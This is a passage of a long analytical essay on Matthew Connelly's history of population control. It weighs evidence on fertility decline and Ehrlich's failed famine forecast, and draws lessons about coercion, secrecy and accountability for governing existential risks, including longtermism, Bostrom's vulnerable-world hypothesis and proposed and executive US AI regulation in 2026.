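By 1976, 40 countries had explicit policies to reduce fertility, according to an American Economic Association summary of work by the economists Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro. In *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence*, they observe that most countries have since converged on slightly more than two children per woman, despite large differences in income, schooling and urbanisation, and they argue that population policies were central to the decline. In *The fall in global fertility* (2020), they built a model in which parents choose how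 many children to have and how much to educate them, but also care about the normal family size around them. When they simulated the policies, changing the norm made fertility fall faster and further than it otherwise would have.

A simulation cannot prove this as an experiment could, because its result depends on how the economists model a social norm. But it is consistent with nearly all of Pritchett's data, and it weakens Connelly's claim that population control made little difference. It does not make a case for coercion, though. Helen Epstein wrote in her review of the book for The New York Review of Books that birth rates fell about as fast in countries with limited programmes as in those with very aggressive ones.

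Connelly credits the emancipation of women with lowering fertility, relying on studies in which women's education is the strongest correlate of low fertility. Pritchett would expect schooling to matter, because it changes how many children women want, but he left the size of the effect to later research. Recent declines suggest that education is not enough as a general explanation. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), report that the fall has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern.

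Connelly also contrasts emancipation with family planning too sharply. A woman in purdah who could get a contraceptive injection at home, whatever her husband's relatives thought, gained some control over her life through a family planning programme. Connelly would presumably welcome that, but it means the two causes sometimes worked together.

### The case for voluntary family planning

Kristof called the book "useful, important but ultimately unbalanced". He suggested that one could write a withering history of medicine by concentrating on the patients whom doctors bled or infected, but people would still be glad to have doctors. He acknowledged that family planners had made grievous mistakes and stayed silent too long about forced sterilisation, but thought they had learned from this and were now saving vast numbers of lives.

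Epstein found that nearly all her friends in the field were angry with Connelly for "dredging up" the past. She agreed that he dwelt too much on coercive programmes and too little on how contraception had helped women, for example by letting them space births, which makes childbirth and infancy safer. But she disagreed that he should have kept quiet, arguing that the programmes' own mistakes had given their religious opponents arguments to use against them, and that Connelly had only reported those mistakes.

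Jane O'Sullivan makes a stronger defence in an essay for The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. She argues that most programmes of the 1960s to 1980s were voluntary, and that people now remember China's policy when they should remember Thailand's success. Her point about memory is fair, since a history organised around abuses will include less about clinics where nothing terrible happened. But she writes that she knows of no case in which the early family planning organisations advocated coercion. C. P. Blacker of the IPPF is a counterexample, since he thought some governments might need compulsion.

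O'Sullivan also credits government campaigns for every rapid fall in fertility, and claims that fertility fell only very slowly once governments stopped talking about population after Cairo. Her successes include South Korea, Thailand, Iran and Mauritius, but these countries were changing in many other ways at the same time. Pritchett points out that in Thailand the share of adult women with no schooling fell from 60% to 20% in 25 years, and income per head tripled in 30. World fertility also kept falling after Cairo. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the total fertility rate has fallen by almost a third, from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25.

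Kristof had predicted that opponents of family planning would seize gleefully on the book, and they did. C-Fam, a group that opposes abortion, presented it as an exposure of "manufactured" scares. Anne Barbeau Gardiner, a Catholic critic, wrote in *Global Population Control* that Connelly had assembled a great deal of evidence for her side but failed to understand it, because he celebrated reproductive rights at the end. She regards those rights as population control under another name. The First Things reviewer was also disappointed that he rejected the idea of a global conspiracy by wealthy white elites.

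Connelly treats a woman's right to refuse sterilisation and her right to use contraception as the same right, whereas Gardiner's reading requires them to be opposites. In Cato Unbound's *When It Comes to Fertility* (2011), Connelly declined to rank the crimes of those who stopped people having children against the crimes of those who forced women to bear them. He could see no way to calculate the toll of unwanted births on women's health and compare it with the tragedy of women denied children. He therefore wanted to base family planning on reproductive rights rather than birth rates.

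This protects voluntary services from the argument over whether they reduce births, but it makes raising money harder. Donors who feared a catastrophe provided more money than the agencies could spend, and appeals to a right have never raised that much. C-Fam quotes Günther and Harttgen as reporting that international aid for family planning fell by 30% between 1995 and 2008. Some people blamed Pritchett's paper for part of the fall. Religious conservatives in the US Congress surely contributed too.

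### Ehrlich's famine and today's birth rates

Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in the 1970s, but they killed a few million people in all, not the hundreds of millions that Paul Ehrlich had forecast. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, and average cereal yields worldwide have about tripled since the early 1960s. DuBoff argues in *The Population Panic, Then and Now* that Ehrlich made two main errors. He underestimated how much farming could improve, and he blamed environmental damage on the number of people when it depends heavily on how much the rich consume.

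Pritchett's slides *Swimming?* (2008), from a conference session where Connelly met his critics, compare several such warnings with the outcomes. The movement had feared famine, but there was a food glut. It had thought Japan overpopulated with 83 million people, but the population grew to 127 million while income per head rose tenfold.

The demographer Kevin McQuillan objects that this is hindsight. In the 1950s and 1960s, each new projection of world population soon proved too low, and policymakers had good reason to worry about how societies would cope. He adds that supporters of aggressive programmes can claim, with some justification, that their alarm helped bring birth rates down. If so, the forecast may have failed because people acted on it.

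That defence does not work for the famine. About 3.55 billion people were alive in 1968, and twelve more years of growth at 2% would have given

3.55 × 1.02^12 ≈ 4.5 billion.

The world's population in 1980 was about 4.4 billion, nearly as many people as Ehrlich had expected, and farmers managed to feed most of them. Fewer births therefore cannot have prevented mass starvation in the 1970s. Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation did much more to prevent it. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations had paid for some of the crop research, so worry about population may have helped, but through plant breeding rather than sterilisation.

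The longer-term danger is harder to rule out. Had growth continued at 2% until 2026, the world would have about 11 billion people instead of roughly 8.3 billion, and the number would still be doubling every 35 years. Growth could not have continued at that rate indefinitely, and it slowed because fertility fell. Connelly can fairly say that couples would have chosen smaller families anyway, though De Silva and Tenreyro's model suggests that they would have done so more slowly. We can't know how a world of 11 billion would have fared, so it is too strong to say that the danger was never real. But the evidence does show that Ehrlich's deadline was wrong, and it was the deadline that made compulsion seem excusable.

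By 2025 the more prominent fear was that there would be too few people. Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, drew on a talk in which Fernández-Villaverde put Colombia's fertility rate at 1.06 and Iran's at 1.44. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN's 2024 projections had the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and more than half of all countries were already below 2.1 births per woman. The UN put the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade before.

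Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056. They think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility for the first time. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, which is one reason to take their forecast seriously. Still, a forecast for 2056 has to assume that today's trends will continue, as the forecasts of the 1960s did.

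Elon Musk says that low birth rates "will end civilization", and some governments now pay people to have children. Singapore has budgeted nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood in 2026, after its total fertility rate fell to 0.87. Connelly distrusted this kind of policy well before it became popular. In Cato Unbound, he argued against the economist Bryan Caplan, who favoured tax incentives for larger families. Connelly asked who would want to live in a society that maximised fertility, and warned against "fiddling with something that we do not really understand".

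## What does the history imply for governing existential risks, and what has Connelly said?

When Connelly gave that warning in 2011, he was already studying other feared catastrophes. From 2009 to 2013 he directed Columbia's Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, where student researchers studied the history and future of planetary threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2023) named him its next director, it reported that he had also joined a US Department of Homeland Security team that tried to forecast long-range threats to infrastructure. These roles show that he does not consider warnings of disaster foolish in themselves.

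### Connelly on catastrophe and AI

Much of Connelly's later work concerns how governments forecast disasters. In 2012 he and nine co-authors, including Kaufman and Paine, published *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* in the *American Historical Review*. It points out that since the Second World War the United States has spent heavily on intelligence estimates, scenarios and simulations, and comparatively little on official history and archives. The title is a retort attributed to Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the 1960s. Neither he nor the general had fought a nuclear war, so the general's experience gave him no advantage, but Enthoven had nothing to check his models against either.

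*The Declassification Engine* (2023), Connelly's history of American official secrecy, comes closest to linking catastrophe with accountability. In it, he wrote that nothing is more dangerous than a nuclear superpower that does not answer to its own people. He also argued that leaders who call an attack completely unexpected can use the surprise to justify more spying and military spending.

CSER, his new employer, announced in 2023 that Connelly was writing a book about "the history of the end of the world", on how big institutions have predicted and prepared for the worst threats. CSER's profile of him, posted after he left in January 2025, still listed the book as a work in progress. In the announcement, CSER also said that *Fatal Misconception* appeared when experts were warning of Malthusian famines, and that fertility then fell and China dropped its one-child policy. CSER was commenting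 on the forecasts and did not mention the coercion.

In February 2024 Connelly shared a stage in Cambridge with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just lectured on *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*. CSER's report of the evening (2024) lists Connelly on the panel but omits what he said, so his words here come from an automatic transcript that misspells his name. Harari called AI an alien invasion that humanity might unite against. Connelly replied that some humans "seem to be welcoming the invaders". He meant accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and said they reminded him of millenarian movements, which looked forward to the end of this world because they believed the next would be better. Harari agreed, and said the dream of a perfect world gives people "an open check" to do horrendous things.

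Connelly was talking about people who hope for an AI takeover, so it would be wrong to quote him against people who fear one. That evening he also predicted that our children will think some of our moral assumptions were wrong, just as we think some of Lincoln's and Gandhi's were, and he asked for some humility. Anyone who plans for the distant future based on present values has reason to take that seriously.

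Connelly is now vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia, and his recent statements about AI mostly concern students. Inside Higher Ed's *Why One AI Administrator Is Skeptical of AI* (2026) reports that he has used machine learning for 15 years and sees a worrying shift as more students turn to generative AI. In Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom* (2026), he said that both the technology's abilities and its "outrageous errors" astonish him. He is helping to run a randomised trial of teaching methods meant to make students less reliant on chatbots.

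Connelly has not applied *Fatal Misconception* to longtermism or AI governance in any known text. Other people have to make that argument, and he is not responsible for it.

### The argument from the book

The argument can be reconstructed in four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the whole human future is at stake, almost any harm to people alive today looks cheap.
2. Experts who have understood the danger believe they know what is good for everyone else.
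3. Since the public is slow to understand, the experts work through institutions that voters do not control.
4. The costs fall on people who had no say.
5. So a movement against existential risk is liable to end in abuses like those of India's Emergency.

The claim about stakes goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, according to an article on existential risk in The New York Review of Books. Most people think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone also rules out all the people who might have lived later.

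Some arithmetic shows how far this can take a planner. Suppose a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century. That makes

10^9 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^16 lives.

If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a policy that lowers its chance by one in a million saves 10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10 lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive. A planner who counted only those lives could excuse eight million sterilisations, or far worse. The one in a million would also be a guess, because nobody can observe an averted extinction, just as nobody can observe an averted birth.

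Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now campaigns against the view, told the Taipei Times (2023) that the idea of near-infinite future value becomes dangerous once people think that ends can justify means. The newspaper gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. When a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent this, he answered that enough had to survive "to form a viable reproductive population", and later deleted the message. Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) describes a milder case. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of CSER, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. That may well be correct, but Torres worries that harms that don't count as existential risks start to seem unimportant, however many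 people they kill.

Longtermists answer that valuing the future does not commit anyone to ignoring rights. Toby Ord, a student of Parfit's, warns readers of *The Precipice* (2020) never to give in to the feeling that immense stakes license them to do whatever it takes, partly because a single person without integrity could stain the whole cause. The population movement's leaders had scruples too, and some still gave way under pressure, so it matters whether an institution can enforce Ord's rule when its members are frightened. On the other hand, the case for population control never depended on astronomical numbers of future lives. Stephen Enke used ordinary cost-benefit analysis to make paying the poor to be sterilised look like a bargain.

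*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, best supports the claim that experts presume to know others' interests. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three pillars. Transhumanism holds that technology could give people better, posthuman lives, total utilitarianism holds that more happy lives make a better world, and strong longtermism holds that securing the far future is our overwhelming duty. Together these imply that failing to reach that future would itself be an existential catastrophe. A society that chose to stop at roughly today's technology and lived contentedly for a million years could therefore count as a disaster, though few of its members would agree. Presuming to know their interests in this way is close to the misconception in Connelly's title.

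Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from theories about what its future ought to be, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate about policy. The separation seems right, since people can want to prevent extinction without being transhumanists. Deliberation would help, but the Indian record shows its limits, because an elected legislature in Maharashtra passed a compulsory sterilisation bill. People need both a vote and rights that a frightened majority can't remove.

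### Bostrom's hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the field, has described the kind of policy that critics fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has mostly drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, and others would have followed.

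Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction. If he is right, two general remedies are very effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might require, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings, and officers would step in when someone seemed to be making a weapon.

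Bostrom does not say the hypothesis is true, and he presents the tags as a thought experiment. He concedes that such a system could help a despot, and that a bad regime with those powers might never fall, which would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. He writes that building the means of "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even when nobody intends to use them.

These concessions matter, but the history is a reason not to rely on them too much. Bernard Berelson also had doubts about coercion, but he still called for research on involuntary birth control. However, Bostrom published his thought experiment for anyone to criticize, and no government has acted on it, whereas population advisers had targets, staff and a budget in the countries they advised.

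### Money and representation

People who work on existential risk have rich donors, as the population establishment did. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that Elon Musk gave millions to CSER and the Future of Life Institute and sat on both advisory boards. Open Philanthropy, funded by a co-founder of Facebook, pledged more than $15 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. That is less than the Ford Foundation spent on population in 1966 alone, when a dollar bought several times as much. Private funding doesn't show that the donors escape democratic control, because it pays for research and campaigning, and voters can reject what the campaigners propose. The Indian villagers' trouble began when officials adopted the population campaigners' proposals and set targets for carrying them out.

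Representation is a harder problem because poor people today may have no say in a policy that burdens them, and future people have no say in any policy. Someone has to speak for future people if their interests are to be considered. Indian villagers who resisted sterilisation could at least vote in the 1977 election, but future people can never object that whoever spoke for them got it wrong.

Connelly's idea of unaccountable power also applies to AI companies. If AI might kill large numbers of people, the companies that build it are imposing that risk on people who cannot vote them out and mostly don't know what happens inside their laboratories. Regulation could make that power more accountable, so the argument from *Fatal Misconception* is a poor reason to leave AI companies alone.

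### Ozone and smallpox

One history cannot show that fear of catastrophe leads to coercion. Governments have acted on other global alarms, with different results.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, before researchers had settled what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production of the gases. They later tightened the cuts into a near-total ban, and every UN member state has joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s.

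The treaty did put pressure on countries that stayed out, because members restricted trade with them. But a fairly small number of chemical companies made the gases, and the public had to accept little more than a different refrigerator. Poor countries received ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they also received money from a fund, and they hold half the seats on its executive committee. Anyone with the right instruments could check whether the ozone was recovering.

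Smallpox eradication is a less comforting case because it included force. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The campaign ended a disease that had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it was one of the best things governments have ever done together. But *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995), by the historian Paul Greenough, documents how foreign epidemiologists and local health workers entered homes and vaccinated people who were resisting them. Some of this happened in India in 1974 and 1975, just before the Emergency.

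A person who refuses vaccination during an outbreak can infect the neighbours within weeks, so the case for compulsory vaccination is much stronger than the case for stopping a couple from having a sixth child. India's earlier smallpox programme had set targets for vaccinations, which workers could meet by vaccinating the same schoolchildren again while outbreaks continued elsewhere. The later campaign looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. Because a smallpox rash is visible, officials could tell whether they were succeeding, and they could stop when no cases remained. Population planners had no such finishing point, and much of the harm from their programme came from pursuing a number that was only a proxy for their real aim. These differences don't show that the forced vaccinations were necessary, and abuses occurred in the smallpox campaign even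 though its cause was good, its forecast was correct and it succeeded.

### How AI differs

Most current proposals for reducing the risk from AI would bind the companies that train the most powerful models. These companies are few and rich, they have good lawyers, and a rule that delays a product doesn't interfere with anyone's body. They resemble the makers of chlorofluorocarbons far more than they resemble Indian villagers. But if building a dangerous system became cheap enough, rules for a few companies would no longer be sufficient, and governments would be tempted to monitor what ordinary people did with their computers. Such a system would be what Bostrom calls a black ball, and the history of population control would then apply much more directly.

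Many longtermists want the future to contain more people, so they are unlikely to revive campaigns for fewer births. But they could make the opposite mistake and pressure people to have children. Connelly's objection to managing other people's fertility applies equally to that pressure.

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics, compares Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass death to Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and calls both men fatalists. Their tone is similar. But Noahpinion, in *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, attributes Ehrlich's failure to better farming technology and falling fertility, and neither has any bearing on whether people can control a machine more capable than they are. Ehrlich's record is a good reason to distrust confident deadlines, including Yudkowsky's, and to ask what evidence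 would change a forecaster's mind, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Another reason a long list of failed doomsday predictions is weak evidence is that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Connelly made a related point at Cambridge, where he recalled political scientists who say they can explain 97% of the variation in hundreds of wars, and asked what use that is if the exceptions are the world wars.

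The comparison seems most useful for AI policy now on the question of secrecy. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) draw lessons from earlier efforts against global threats. One is to manage the pace of scientific research, and another is to put findings in the public domain. These can conflict, since a published method for building a pathogen could help a murderer. But if an authority slows research and hides its reasons, people have to trust its judgment, and the population establishment did not deserve that trust.

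### Two American cases from 2026

Connelly's idea of accountability suggests asking whether the people under any such authority can vote it out, sue it, and see what it is doing.

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities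 grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

These proposals do fairly well on all three questions. Voters can read them and remove the politicians who wrote them, and opponents can try to amend them. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act matters most because it would give a remedy to people who never agreed to the risk. But evaluators who work inside a company may come to depend on it for information and perhaps for their next job. Governments that took their population advice from the people who ran the programmes had a similar problem. An open process can also produce a bad law or none at all, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

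The executive branch has moved faster and with less scrutiny. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

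Some secrecy is defensible, since a full account of what testers found could help an attacker. But officials could publish the rules, the grounds for blocking a model and how to appeal without revealing dangerous results. Unless they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is stopping hazardous models, letting them through or favouring certain companies. Going to court is also difficult, because American law largely exempts export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Rafael Salas shielded the UN population fund from scrutiny in much the same way. The companies burdened by the American framework can look after themselves, so the harm would probably fall on the public, if the tests were poor and nobody could find out. Unlike Americans, people in other countries who use the same models cannot eventually vote out the president responsible.
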